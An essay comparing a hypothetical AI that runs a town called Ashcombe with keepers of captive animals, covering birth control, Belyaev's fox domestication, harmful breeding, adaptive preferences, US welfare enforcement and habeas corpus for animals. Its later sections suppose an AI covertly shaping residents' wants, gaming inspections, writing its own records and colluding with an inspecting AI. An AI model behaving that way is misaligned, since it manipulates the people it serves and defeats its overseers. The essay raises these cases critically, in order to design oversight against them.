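*The good of the population.* Humanity as a whole has no need of a studbook, though a colony of 200 people might worry about inbreeding. Information could do much of the work there. Since the 1970s, voluntary testing has helped cut births of children with Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited condition, by more than 90% among Jews in the United States and Canada. Couples learned whether they both carried the gene and decided what to do. An AI could offer the same information without assigning anyone a husband. (Breeding people for traits the AI likes would be a further step.)

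*The good of the unborn.* An AI might forbid a birth because the child would suffer. People sometimes decide not to conceive for that reason. But an AI that controlled living conditions could usually improve them instead, and it would be at fault if Ashcombe were too miserable for children.

The AI could also reverse this argument and say that replacing old people with babies would give more individuals a life, much like the case for replacing old zoo animals with young ones. But an 80-year-old who dies to make room loses the rest of her life, while a child who is never conceived isn't there to lose anything. Someone who cares only about total happiness might find this difference hard to explain, which seems to me a reason to care about more than the total.

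### Bans, pressure and comfort

An AI could reduce births without banning them. It might explain that space is running short, offer free contraception or charge parents for the extra land a child will need. These measures leave the decision with the parents, up to a point. But a keeper that controls all the food and housing can set the price so high that it amounts to a ban, as China's fines did for poor families.

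Comfort could have a similar effect without pressure. Ashcombe's residents don't need children to support them in old age, and they have 40 choirs and hundreds of dishes to enjoy. They might put off having children until it was too late. If women there had 1.05 children on average, half the number needed to replace the population, and nobody moved in, the town's population would halve each generation. After ten generations, or about 300 years, it would have about ten people.

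A falling birth rate doesn't show that the AI has done anything wrong. South Korean women averaged about 0.7 children each in 2023, and no law stopped them from having more. It matters whether the AI meant to reduce births and whether people knew. If it designed the town's pleasures to keep people childless and didn't tell them, it would be doing much the same as a zookeeper who puts hormones in a giraffe's feed.

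Even an AI that meant no harm should tell residents that their town is shrinking and ask what would help. Surveys often find that people have fewer children than they would like, so some might want bigger apartments or help with childcare.

An AI shouldn't force people to have children, even to save a town. Romania tried something like this in 1966, when it banned most abortions to raise the birth rate. Births almost doubled the next year but soon fell again as women turned to illegal abortions, which killed thousands of them before the ban ended in 1989.

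## May a keeper change bodies and temperaments to suit itself?

A keeper that controls breeding can also change its animals' bodies and temperaments. In Siberia in 1959, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to do this to foxes. He suspected that domestication had always begun with people breeding from the animals least likely to bite them. He also thought that tameness brought other changes, since many domesticated animals have floppy ears, curly tails or patchy coats that their wild relatives lack. Biologists call this set of features the *domestication syndrome*.

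Belyaev and his colleague Lyudmila Trut started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms. Someone put a hand into each fox's cage and scored its reaction. According to *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018), only the tamest 10% became parents of the next generation, and no other trait counted.

Animal breeders predict the effect of such a rule with a simple equation:

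$$R = h^2 S$$

$S$ is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, $h^2$ is the share of the differences between animals that comes from inherited genes, and $R$ is how much the next generation improves. Trut put $h^2$ for tameness at about 0.35. At that value, if foxes average 4 on a ten-point tameness scale and the chosen parents average 7, the cubs should average about 5.

Within six generations, some foxes licked people's hands, wagged their tails when people came and whined when they left. In less than a decade, some had floppy ears and curly tails. By the fifteenth generation, the tame foxes had about half as much stress hormone as wild ones.

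### Were the foxes already tame?

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the first foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred them since the 1880s. They disagree with Dugatkin, who describes the foxes as "what amounted to a population of wild foxes." A 1922 photograph shows a promoter of the fur trade holding one in his arms, and six years later he supplied 65 pairs to the Soviet Union. Genetic evidence also supports this history. Rando, Alexander and colleagues, including Trut, studied 369 farm foxes in *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (2024) and found that all their maternal lines were North American.

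So Belyaev's rule probably strengthened a friendliness that some of the foxes already had. When he tried to start with wild river otters, few of them bred and he gave up.

The Canadian farmers had also bred for white markings, and some of their foxes had floppy ears. Lord and colleagues compared Belyaev's tame foxes with farm foxes that nobody had selected for tameness:

| Feature | Tame foxes | Unselected foxes |
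|---|---|---|
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| White spotting | 12% | 1% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Most tame foxes have none of these features. Both populations descend from few animals, so chance could explain even the larger differences. Nobody has shown that the tamest foxes are the most likely to have curly tails or white spots. The evidence from skulls is similar. Kistner, Zink and colleagues measured 73 skulls in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (2021), and both kinds of farm fox differed from wild foxes about three times as much as they differed from each other.

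Defenders of the syndrome have a fair reply. Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, cite the archaeologist Melinda Zeder, who points out that finding the syndrome in farm foxes is no evidence against it, because the foxes may already have been partly domesticated. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* objects that Lord and colleagues' criteria are so strict that they exclude changes found in nearly all domesticated animals.

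The two sides also disagree about what causes the changes. One popular theory is that breeding for calm might disturb neural crest cells, which help form the face, the pigment in the coat and the glands that release stress hormones. Gleeson and Wilson think the changes have no common genetic cause and come from disrupted reproduction. For example, males that no longer fight over mates have less use for features that help them fight.

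Breeding for tameness works, but it may not change what an animal wants. Researchers bred red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of humans. According to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, the birds became calmer and explored less, but they were as keen as ever to perch and bathe in dust. A keeper could easily mistake their calm for contentment.

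### Changes nobody planned

Captivity also changes animals when nobody intends it to. For *Rapid loss of antipredatory behaviour in captive-bred birds* (2015), Carrete and Tella bought parrots and songbirds from Spanish pet markets and moved a stuffed buzzard toward their cages. Among birds from species that traders catch in the wild, 94% tried to escape, froze or gave alarm calls, compared with 11% of birds from species that people breed in captivity.

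A second comparison suggests that generations of breeding don't explain this difference. Within the same species, 90% of wild-caught birds reacted, compared with 10% of captive-bred birds whose parents had come from the wild. One generation is very little time for genes to change, so the young birds had probably never learned to fear predators. This matters when birds get loose. Of 33 captive-bred birds that did, 30 ended up caught or back in a cage, including nine that returned by themselves, compared with two of 23 wild-caught birds.

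Bodies can change too. *Cranial morphology of captive mammals* (Siciliano-Martina, Light and Lawing, 2021) found that captive skulls differed from wild ones in 11 of 21 species, none of which keepers had deliberately bred for new traits. Captive lions had longer, wider skulls, while captive cheetahs had shorter, narrower ones. Soft food is a likely cause because chewing shapes bone, but inbreeding may also contribute.

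An AI that handled every emergency in Ashcombe might likewise raise people who couldn't recognize one. That would be fairly easy to fix, since people can learn what their parents never needed to know. Genetic change would be harder to reverse. If restless people kept leaving Ashcombe, and contented people stayed and had children, the town might slowly become tamer without anyone choosing the parents. But six generations, which took six years in the foxes, would take at least 150 in humans.

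### Did humans domesticate themselves?

Some researchers think something like this has already happened to humans. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham argues that early humans banded together to kill violent bullies, so hot-tempered men left fewer descendants. Humans attack each other in sudden anger far less often than chimpanzees do. They also have smaller, flatter faces than their ancestors had, which looks a little like the domestication syndrome.

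The argument from faces is weaker now that the syndrome itself is in doubt. Kistner and colleagues conclude that skull shape can't reliably show whether an animal has become more docile, and cooked food could also have made human faces smaller. *Human Social Evolution* raises a rival explanation for the behavior, asking whether humans became better at controlling their tempers rather than milder by nature.

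Popular writers often add that human brains have shrunk. Huxiu's *AI驯化人，是不是人驯化狗的下一集？* (2026), a Chinese essay on whether AI will domesticate people as people domesticated dogs, reports a drop from 1,500 to 1,350 milliliters and compares it with the smaller brains of pigs, dogs and cats. But researchers dispute when human brains shrank, and whether they did at all. The animal evidence is weak too. Lord, Larson and Karlsson report in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that average-sized dogs show no significant difference from modern wolves in relative brain size. Scicluna, Parrott and colleagues (2025) report in *Long-term impacts of captivity on skull morphology and endocranial volume* that fat-tailed dunnarts, which are mouse-sized marsupials, had brains 3.8% larger after tens of generations in captivity.

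Self-domestication is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that nobody has confirmed. Even if it is true, it wouldn't entitle a keeper to continue the process.

### Flat faces and fast growth

Deliberate breeding has harmed some dogs. Breeders of pugs and bulldogs selected for flatter faces, but the soft tissue inside the skull didn't shrink to match. Many of these dogs have narrow nostrils and a palate that partly blocks the airway, so they struggle to breathe, sleep and cool down. Yet in a British survey published in 2012, more than half of the owners of dogs with clear signs of obstructed breathing said their dog had no breathing problem.

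Norway's Animal Welfare Act requires breeding to produce "robust animals that function well" (Eurogroup for Animals, *Landmark ruling against unethical dog breeding in Norway*). An animal protection society used this rule to sue the Norwegian Kennel Club, two breed clubs and six breeders. In October 2023, Norway's Supreme Court ruled that breeding Cavalier King Charles spaniels, which are prone to heart disease and to skulls too small for their brains, was unlawful. It allowed breeding of English bulldogs to continue under a specific program (*Breeding of the Cavalier King Charles spaniel is a violation*).

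The bulldog ruling may not change much. The Norwegian Kennel Club's *English Bulldogs can still be bred* says the court requires the same health tests that the club already required. Other governments have gone further. Since 2019, the Netherlands has barred breeding from the flattest-faced dogs, whatever their breed. The European Union approved a dog and cat welfare law in 2026 (Vázquez (2026), *New EU Laws Aim to Protect Dogs & Cats From Illegal Breeding*). The version that negotiators agreed on in November 2025 banned breeding for exaggerated features that cause significant health risks.

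Farmers have changed chickens even more. In 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues gave the same feed to modern meat chickens and to birds from a line that breeders had left unchanged since 1957. At eight weeks, the old kind weighed 0.9 kilograms and the modern kind 4.2. Many fast-growing birds become lame. Breeding has also given them a huge appetite, and their parents, which have to live long enough to breed, would grow dangerously fat if they ate as much as they wanted. Farmers therefore ration the parents' food, which leaves them hungry for much of their lives.

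Some keepers alter the animal after it is born. Crowded hens may peck each other to death, so farmers trim their beaks, which are full of nerves. Bored pigs bite each other's tails, so farmers cut the tails short. Both operations can prevent worse injuries, and simply stopping them might leave more animals wounded. But Norway, Sweden and Finland ban beak trimming, and pigs bite less when they have plenty of straw to root in. Farmers often use these operations because they are cheaper than better housing.

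### The blind hens

In 2008, the philosopher Paul Thompson discussed a stranger way to avoid improving the barn. Some chickens are blind from birth because of a mutation, and they seem to mind crowding less than other chickens do. This suggests an argument for breeding them:

1. Hens in crowded barns suffer.
2. Blind hens would suffer less there.
3. Breeding blind hens doesn't take sight away from any hen, because each of them would never have existed with working eyes.
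4. So a farmer who cares about how hens feel should breed blind ones.

Most people find the conclusion repugnant. Thompson thought that the arguments for such changes were nevertheless easier to state than the arguments against them.

Bernard Rollin, who accused industrial farmers of breaking their contract with animals, came close to accepting the conclusion. He believed that every animal has a nature, or *telos*, such as a pig's urge to root, and that keepers must respect it. But he thought keepers owe this duty to the animal, not to its nature. If a hen had no urge to nest, a cage without a nest wouldn't frustrate her. His rule was that altered animals must be no worse off than the stock they came from, though he would still have preferred farmers to improve the barn instead.

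Rollin's rule forbids breeding flat-faced dogs and lame chickens, but it permits breeding foxes like Belyaev's, which are calmer around people than their ancestors were. Whether it permits breeding blind hens depends partly on how blindness affects them. In 2011, researchers comparing blind and sighted chickens saw blind ones walking in circles and pecking at the air, so blindness may cause problems of its own. A blind hen also goes without whatever pleasure hens get from seeing.

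But suppose that blind hens really did feel better in the barn. Many people would still object that the farmer had altered the hens to tolerate harmful conditions instead of improving the conditions. Imagine a landlord who won't repair the heating and gives his tenants a harmless drug that stops them from feeling cold. They are as comfortable as they would be in a warm apartment, but the landlord had a duty to fix the heating and altered the tenants instead.

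The objection exposes a weakness in Rollin's rule, which compares the blind hen with sighted hens in the same barn and so allows more alterations the worse the barn is. A farmer who can afford a better barn should have to compare her with a sighted hen in the better barn. If no better barn were possible, breeding blind hens would be much easier to defend. Norway's law may avoid the problem because it also forbids breeding likely to impair natural behavior, regardless of how the animal feels.

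### Making people easier to please

Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* argues that AI is more likely to domesticate humans, by making them dependent on it, than to kill them. The argument rests partly on AI needing people to maintain its servers, which may stop being true as robots improve. But an AI that kept people for any reason would be tempted to change their bodies and temperaments to suit itself, and it would have better tools for doing so than a fox breeder has.

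Ashcombe's AI could give the 1,000 residents who feel useless real responsibility. It could also put a mild drug in the water, choose embryos with placid temperaments, teach children that only eccentrics care about town planning, or talk each unhappy resident out of their ambitions. If the methods worked and had no side effects, the town would score better on every domain.

Rollin's rule would allow all of this, since nobody would feel worse. The drug might make the retired engineer feel much better, but it wouldn't stop the river from flooding.

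The embryo case is closest to that of the blind hens, because the placid children might never have existed otherwise and would have nothing to complain about. But the AI would still have chosen to run a town in which only placid people could be happy.

### Sour grapes

In one of Aesop's fables, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to explain *adaptive preferences*, which are wants that shrink, without the person noticing, to fit what is available. He distinguished them from wants that people change on purpose, as a monk does when he decides to want less and trains himself to live without possessions.

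A satisfaction score can't detect this kind of change. Suppose the engineer has ten wishes for the town and the AI has granted six:

$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{\text{wishes granted}}{\text{wishes held}} = \frac{6}{10}$$

The AI can raise her score to 100% by granting her other four wants (10/10) or by getting her to forget them (6/6). If a survey asks only how satisfied she is, she will give the same answer either way. Preference tests would miss the difference too, because they measure only current wants.

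To detect whether an AI had changed a person's temperament to suit itself, an inspector would have to compare her present wishes with her earlier ones and ask what changed them. If she had written eleven letters about a flood wall and then stopped, for example, the inspector should ask why. The records would have to be kept where the AI couldn't edit them.

But distrusting everyone who has adapted would be a mistake. People with serious disabilities often rate their lives much higher than outsiders expect, and many find it insulting to be told they are fooling themselves. A man who loses the use of his legs and comes to love wheelchair basketball may have a very good life. That wouldn't excuse someone who injured him on purpose, or a town that didn't build ramps, to save money, because he seemed cheerful.

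An AI couldn't avoid influencing people altogether, either. Every school shapes what children want, and the engineer might change her mind if the AI showed her good measurements of the river. That would be fine if she could check the measurements and was free to remain unconvinced. It would also be fine for the AI to treat her depression if she asked it to. Changes are suspicious when they work without people's knowledge, or when they spare the keeper from doing something it owes them.

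Asking for consent would help, but only if the AI asked before the drug was in the water, because afterward most of Ashcombe would probably vote to keep it there.

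## Who writes the welfare standards, and are they kept?

Norway's Supreme Court could rule against spaniel breeders because Norwegian law protects dogs from harmful breeding. Many animals have no such legal protection. Keepers know the most about keeping animals and would lose the most from strict rules. In the United States, they have influenced which animals the rules cover, what the rules require and who checks compliance.

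### Which animals count as animals

The main American law on captive animals is the Animal Welfare Act of 1966. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Enforcement of the Animal Welfare Act* (2025), it began as a response to people stealing pets and selling them to laboratories. It now also covers zoos, circuses, transport and commercial breeding. The U.S. Code defines "animal" broadly enough to include most warm-blooded species, then excludes:

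- birds, rats and mice bred for research;
- horses not used for research;
- farm animals raised for food or fiber, or used in studies of how to feed, breed or manage them more efficiently.

The Act therefore counts a pig in a heart surgery experiment as an animal, but not one in an experiment on pig feed. In 2024, it covered somewhat over a million animals. American farms raise about 10 billion land animals for food each year (Scott-Reid, 2026, *Trump’s ‘New Era of Animal Welfare’ Excludes Almost All Farm Animals*). A separate federal law requires humane slaughter, but the government doesn't apply it to chickens, which make up most of the 10 billion.

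For decades, the US Department of Agriculture left laboratory rats and mice out of its rules under the Animal Welfare Act. In 2000, it settled a lawsuit by agreeing to consider including them. Research organizations lobbied against this, and in 2002 Congress wrote the exclusion into the Act. The 2002 law also ordered a study of what it would cost to include them. Laboratories with federal health grants must follow separate rules that do cover mice, but a private company without such a grant doesn't have to.

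### Whatever farmers usually do

State cruelty laws cover farm animals, but most exempt common farming practices. Pennsylvania's law exempts "normal agricultural operations," which it defines as what farmers do "year after year." A painful practice therefore becomes legal if enough farmers adopt it.

Without such exemptions, a prosecutor who knew nothing about cattle might charge a farmer for castrating a calf. But customary practices are mostly the ones farmers find practical and affordable, and they can still hurt animals. In 2008, New Jersey's Supreme Court struck down a state rule that treated farming methods as humane if agricultural colleges commonly taught them.

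*Application of the Five Domains model to food chain management* (Beausoleil, Swanson and colleagues, 2023) reports that fewer than half of the states have laws on how farmers must keep animals. These laws are mostly about housing for calves, pregnant sows and hens. Industry programs and private guidelines cover most everyday care.

### Inspection by colleagues

The Association of Zoos and Aquariums accredits its members every five years, after an inspection by a team made up largely of people from other member zoos. These people know far more about elephants than most government inspectors do, and the association can be strict. In 2021, it took away the accreditation of the Columbus Zoo in Ohio, one of the country's best known. But inspectors who work for zoos have a reason to be lenient, since the zoo they inspect this year may later send an inspector to their own.

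Private accreditation can also weaken public inspection. Since February 2019, the USDA has done only partial inspections of some laboratories accredited by a private nonprofit. It didn't announce the change, and Harvard researchers discovered it through a public records request (Offord, in *USDA Only Carries Out Partial Inspections of Some Animal Labs*). Two animal protection groups sued, arguing that the Act requires a full inspection every year. A court dismissed the case, and in May 2025 the groups were appealing.

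### A monkey's psychological well-being

In 1985, Congress told the USDA to require "a physical environment adequate to promote the psychological well-being" of captive primates. This was ambitious for its time because it covered their minds as well as their health.

The department issued its rule in 1991. *Environment enhancement to promote psychological well-being* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) requires each facility to "develop, document, and follow" its own plan, directed by its own veterinarian. The plan must address the animals' social needs, enrichment, the use of restraints and special cases such as infants. The veterinarian can exempt an animal for its health, and the laboratory's animal care committee can exempt one for an experiment. Inspectors can ask to see the plan, but the facility doesn't have to get it approved.

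The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the USDA agency that enforces the Act, defends this flexibility in *Animal Welfare; Draft Policy on Environment Enhancement for Nonhuman Primates* (1999). There are more than 240 primate species, from marmosets to gorillas, so a rule that suits one may harm another. Congress gave the USDA no power to interfere with research itself. Facilities could also improve their plans as scientists learned more, which a fixed list of toys and perches wouldn't allow.

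Critics thought the department had handed its job to the laboratories. A federal judge agreed in 1993 and again in 1996. An appeals court threw out the 1993 ruling because the plaintiffs had no right to sue, and in 2000 it upheld the department's rule.

By then, APHIS knew that the rule wasn't working well. It had surveyed its inspectors in 1996 and found that many facilities didn't know how to write an adequate plan. The inspectors asked how to tell whether anyone was complying. To help, APHIS ranked the housing options in the 1999 draft policy, from living with compatible primates at the top to daily contact with a friendly human as a last resort. It never finalized the policy.

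In 2014, almost 30 years after Congress acted, four groups asked the USDA to set specific minimum standards modeled on the National Institutes of Health's standards for chimpanzees. The Federal Register's *Petition To Develop Specific Ethologically Appropriate Standards for Nonhuman Primates in Research* (2015) summarizes their complaint that laboratories could meet the rule's requirements without achieving its purpose.

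### Measuring the cage or the animal

A *resource measure* checks what the keeper provides, such as space, bedding or water. An *outcome measure* checks the animal's condition, such as whether it limps. *Developing and validating a holistic welfare assessment tool for zoo-housed great apes* (Neufuss, Pullen and colleagues, 2026) explains that zoos often prefer resource measures because they are quick and easy to collect. Outcome measures generally show more accurately how an individual animal is doing.

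American rules require at least 0.4 square meters of floor for a nine-kilogram macaque. An inspector can check this with a tape measure, and a keeper can't easily fake it. But a macaque in a cage of the legal size may still be pulling out its fur. In *Practical Application of the Five Domains Animal Welfare Framework* (2022), the animal scientist Temple Grandin describes visiting farms that provided straw bedding, as welfare programs often require, but used so little that the animals were filthy.

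Outcome measures can mislead too. A farmer might sell his lame cows the week before an audit. If he switched to blind hens, they might look calm in a barn that was still crowded. Some primate facilities told APHIS that their enrichment must be adequate because their animals showed no signs of distress. APHIS's *Final Report on Environmental Enhancement to Promote the Psychological Well-Being* (1999) calls this short-sighted, because the law wasn't meant to let facilities wait until a monkey broke down before improving its cage.

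Using both kinds of measure makes cheating harder, but only if auditors score them separately. Grandin cites a dairy that passed an audit even though 47% of its cows were lame, because it scored well on things like clean water. She prefers a few measures that auditors can observe directly, with a bad enough result on any one of them failing the farm. She also wants precise wording, because one supplier sued its auditors after failing under a vague guideline. The phrase "adequate to promote psychological well-being" would be hard to defend in such a dispute.

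Grandin warns against relying on a farm's records. In her years as an auditor, she found that falsified ones were "very common."

### $5,500 in a year

Even a clear rule does little if nobody enforces it. For the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Animal Care Program Oversight of Dog Breeder Inspections* (2025), auditors accompanied APHIS inspectors on visits to dog breeders. They found that:

- 80% of the breeders they visited were breaking at least one rule;
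- APHIS hadn't kept to its own inspection schedule for 95% of the breeders in the sample;
- 57% of the routine inspections they watched skipped something, such as medications or some of the enclosures;
- APHIS had closed 69% of the complaints late.

At one kennel, two inspectors did not notice that the dogs had no water until auditors pointed it out, and only one of the inspectors then included it in the final report. Inspectors are unlikely to be more careful when no auditor is watching.

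The 80% may overstate the problem among breeders in general, because the audit checked whether selected breeders had fixed earlier violations. The public version also blacks out the numbers behind the percentages, so readers can't tell whether 80% means four breeders out of five or 40 out of 50.

Penalties under the Act have almost disappeared. The 2023 figures below come from the audit and News From The States, the 2024 figures from the Congressional Research Service, and the 2025 figures from APHIS's *Enforcement Summaries*. Fiscal years end in September.

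| Fiscal year | Official warnings | Fines and settlements | Licenses suspended or revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 214 | About $257,000 | 16 |
| 2024 | 134 | $1,068,258 | 16 |
| 2025 | 275 | $5,500 | 3 |

The 2025 total comes to about 31 cents for each of the roughly 17,500 facilities that APHIS oversees. That year, the agency obtained a $20,000 penalty in a single case about cut flowers released before their inspection was complete. It issued more warnings about animals, but it states that a warning is neither a penalty nor an enforcement action.

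One cause is probably the Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, which requires jury trials before federal agencies can impose some fines. According to Courthouse News, the Animal Welfare Institute counted 63 fines under the Act in the 15 months up to the decision and only five afterward. But the decision was about fines, so it doesn't directly explain why APHIS also suspended or revoked far fewer licenses. Fines were often low before the decision, too. Rise for Animals, a campaign group, cites an audit that found the USDA had reduced potential fines for research facilities by an average of 86%.

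The agency has also lost staff. It had 130 inspectors and supervisors in fiscal 2024 and 115 by March 2025. CM Law Library Blog's *U.S. APHIS Inspector Shortage Threatens Animal Welfare Act Oversight* cites a later count of 77 inspectors, which may not include supervisors.

In September 2026, the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, promised to do better for dogs, announcing new standards, training and staff. In October, Rollins said that the days when inspectors might fine a breeder and then leave "are over." Less than two weeks later, USDA lawyers argued in court that the Act doesn't require the department to enforce it (The Cherokee Chronicle Times' *U.S. Department of Agriculture argues it’s not required to enforce Animal Welfare*). Under that argument, the department can still choose to enforce the Act, but it could also stop whenever it liked. In November, the department suspended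 an Iowa dog dealer's license for 21 days (Mike-DefendAnimals (2026), in *USDA Suspends Iowa Dog Dealer’s License for 21 Days*).

### Where outside pressure has worked

British zoos face stricter rules. Local councils license them under a 1981 law, and the national government writes the standards. In May 2025, the government published tougher standards, which zoos must meet from May 2027. The new standards require more space for elephants, end pools where visitors touch fish, and restrict the tethering of birds of prey. It is too early to tell how much the animals will benefit, and Neufuss and colleagues note that British zoo inspections also rely on resource measures.

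Some of the best evidence that outside pressure works comes from slaughterhouses. In 1996, Grandin found that only about 30% of the American beef plants she surveyed could reliably stun cattle with one shot. McDonald's began auditing its suppliers in 1999, and about 90% of the audited plants then met the same standard. Grandin helped design the audits, so she isn't a neutral judge, but it is easy to see whether a cow needs a second shot. The plants had a strong reason to improve, because McDonald's could stop buying from them.

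Voters can apply similar pressure. In 2018, Californians approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork, veal and eggs from closely confined animals, even if the farm is in another state. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2023, and thousands of producers now comply, according to Animal Wellness Action's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A brief in the Supreme Court case cited a federal laboratory's research on sow crates. Public News Service (2025) reports that the laboratory has since lost staff, which could leave future campaigns with less evidence.

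State regulators can also act where federal ones don't. Ridglan Farms, which bred beagles for research in Wisconsin, faced nearly 500 state violations but no federal enforcement, according to CBS News' *Thousands of beagles bred for research get a new life*. More than 2,000 of its dogs left in 2026, and Wisconsin permanently barred the man in charge from practicing as a veterinarian (Polcyn (2026), in *Ridglan Farms lead veterinarian 'permanently revoked'*).

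McDonald's, California and Wisconsin all had power that the keepers couldn't take away, and none of them depended on any particular keeper for food or income.

### Inspecting a keeper that is smarter than you

Ashcombe's AI could influence its own rules in the same ways. If it helped to draft a law protecting residents, the definition of "resident" might leave out anyone taking part in a study of how to run towns more efficiently. An exemption for customary practice would be even more dangerous than it is on farms, because farmers differ in what they do, but if one AI ran every town, its own habits would become the custom.

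Suppose human inspectors visit Ashcombe once a year. The AI runs the trains, so it knows when the inspectors are coming. It also wrote the hospital's records and has talked daily for years with the people they plan to interview. Inspectors missed an empty water bowl at a dog breeder's, even though dog breeders have none of these advantages.

The inspectors should therefore treat the AI's records as claims to check. They could test the water with their own instruments and compare the hospital's figures with residents' paper diaries. They could also roll dice in the street to decide which house to enter. The AI might respond by keeping every house in good order, which would be an acceptable result.

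Interviews are harder, because the inspectors would need to talk to people where the AI can't listen and protect anyone who complained. Privacy wouldn't help with residents who had learned from the AI to think everything was fine, so the inspectors should also talk to people who have left. They should look at what residents can do as well as what they say. For example, they could pick one of the retired engineer's letters about the flood wall, ask an outside expert whether she is right, and find out what the AI did about it.

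Inspectors can catch some harms without being as capable as the keeper, just as an auditor can find missing money without being able to run the bank. Other harms would be too subtle for them, such as a slight slant in how the AI explains the news, and they might need another AI to look for these. If the same company built both AIs, or trained them in the same way, the inspecting AI might share the keeper's faults or even help hide the harm.

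People who evaluate AI systems already depend on the companies that build them. In August 2025, the research group METR published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report first. That doesn't show that OpenAI changed anything important, but readers had to trust that it hadn't. Ashcombe's inspectors should be able to publish what they find without the AI's approval.

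The inspectors in Ashcombe would also need some way to make the AI change. A $5,500 fine wouldn't do it, and shutting the AI down would leave 10,000 people without food or power. Animal inspectors face a smaller version of this problem, because the dogs they take from a bad kennel need somewhere to go. The ASPCA, an animal charity, complains that in 2025 the USDA left every suffering dog where it was. The Ashcombe inspectors could credibly threaten to take the water supply away from the AI only if someone else knew how to run it.

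## Can a captive challenge its keeper in court?

If inspectors failed them, Ashcombe's residents might try to take the AI to court themselves. Prisoners have long been able to do this with a writ of *habeas corpus*, a judge's order to whoever is holding someone captive. The procedure is roughly this:

1. The prisoner, or anyone acting for the prisoner, applies to a judge.
2. Unless the application is clearly hopeless, the judge orders the custodian to produce the prisoner and explain the detention.
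3. The judge decides whether the detention is lawful.
4. If it isn't, the custodian must let the prisoner go.

Judge Matthew Ackerman (2025), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who said the writ existed because the king was entitled to know why anyone, anywhere, was restraining one of his subjects.

Since 2013, the nonprofit Nonhuman Rights Project has asked American courts to issue writs of habeas corpus for chimpanzees and elephants. It wants judges to recognize the animals' right to liberty and send them to sanctuaries.

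Cruelty law would be of little use for this, because prosecutors decide whether to bring cases and have no case against a keeper who follows the rules. An outsider can apply for habeas corpus on a captive's behalf. Judges developed the writ, so in theory they could extend it without new legislation. The Project's founder, Steven Wise, had written a book about James Somerset, an enslaved man whom a London court freed in 1772 after three abolitionists applied for the writ.

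### From Tommy to Happy

The Project's first client was Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owner kept him in a cage in upstate New York. In 2014, an appeals court refused him the writ because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. Another court turned down a chimpanzee named Kiko in 2015 because the Project wanted to move him rather than set him free. That year, a judge made a university defend its use of two research chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo, at a hearing, but she decided that the 2014 ruling required her to deny the writ. The two went to a sanctuary in Georgia in 2018 anyway. The publicity may have helped, though laboratories were already retiring their chimpanzees.

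The best-known case concerned Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo. People captured her in the wild when she was about a year old, and she arrived at the zoo in 1977. Two other elephants later injured her companion so badly that the zoo put the companion down. A second companion fell ill and died. Happy then lived alone for years in an enclosure of about an acre, next to one of the elephants that had attacked her first companion.

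In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, Chief Judge Janet DiFiore (2022) wrote for a five-to-two majority that habeas corpus protects only humans, so Happy stayed at the zoo. The Project hadn't disputed that the zoo obeyed every law on elephant care, so a cruelty case would have failed. In dissent, Judge Rowan Wilson thought Happy deserved a full hearing, and Judge Jenny Rivera would have ordered her move to a sanctuary.

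### Must a rights-holder have duties?

One of the majority's main arguments was the one that had defeated Tommy:

1. Only beings that can bear legal duties can have legal rights of this kind.
2. Elephants can't bear legal duties.
3. So elephants can't have a legal right to liberty.

Babies and people in comas can't bear duties either, yet a court would hear a habeas case on their behalf. DiFiore tries to avoid this problem by saying that animals can bear duties "neither individually nor collectively," whereas humans as a species can. But it is odd to make a baby's rights depend on what other people can do. If a disease killed everyone over three, the surviving children would still have a right not to be locked up.

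Wilson also thinks the argument misunderstands what a right is. He relies on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who held that if X has a right that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty to X to stay off it. X's right doesn't imply that X has duties too. American law, for example, forbids people to capture bald eagles, though the eagles have no duties in return.

The same dispute came up in Michigan, where the Project sought the writ for seven chimpanzees at a roadside zoo. Ackerman cites Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that people can't make covenants with animals because animals don't understand speech. Hobbes recognized that his reasoning also excluded many humans. The Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in July 2026. Its decision, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), gives one sentence of explanation, followed by a long dissent from Justice Elizabeth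 Welch. She cites philosophers who note that, for John Locke, people have rights before they form a society, and governments exist to protect those rights.

I think the duties argument fails, but the majority in Happy's case had a better one. If judges decided who deserves liberty based on the science of intelligence, they might use the same tests on people with severe disabilities. A rule that covers every human, regardless of ability, avoids that danger. But a court could keep that rule and hold that some animals also qualify.

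### Wives, slaves and elephants

Wilson's dissent describes how judges used the writ for people with few legal rights. English courts freed Catherine Marsden, whose husband had locked her in a hayloft, and Deborah D'Vebre, whose husband had put her in a madhouse. In 1852, a New York judge freed eight enslaved people whose owner was taking them from Virginia to Texas, and the state's highest court upheld the decision in 1860.

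Courts issued writs of habeas corpus (the "Great Writ") for people whom slave owners claimed as chattels, or movable property. This history is a good answer to the ruling in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*. In October 2026, Judge Kunselman (2026) rejected a petition for five elephants in that case on the ground that "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ."

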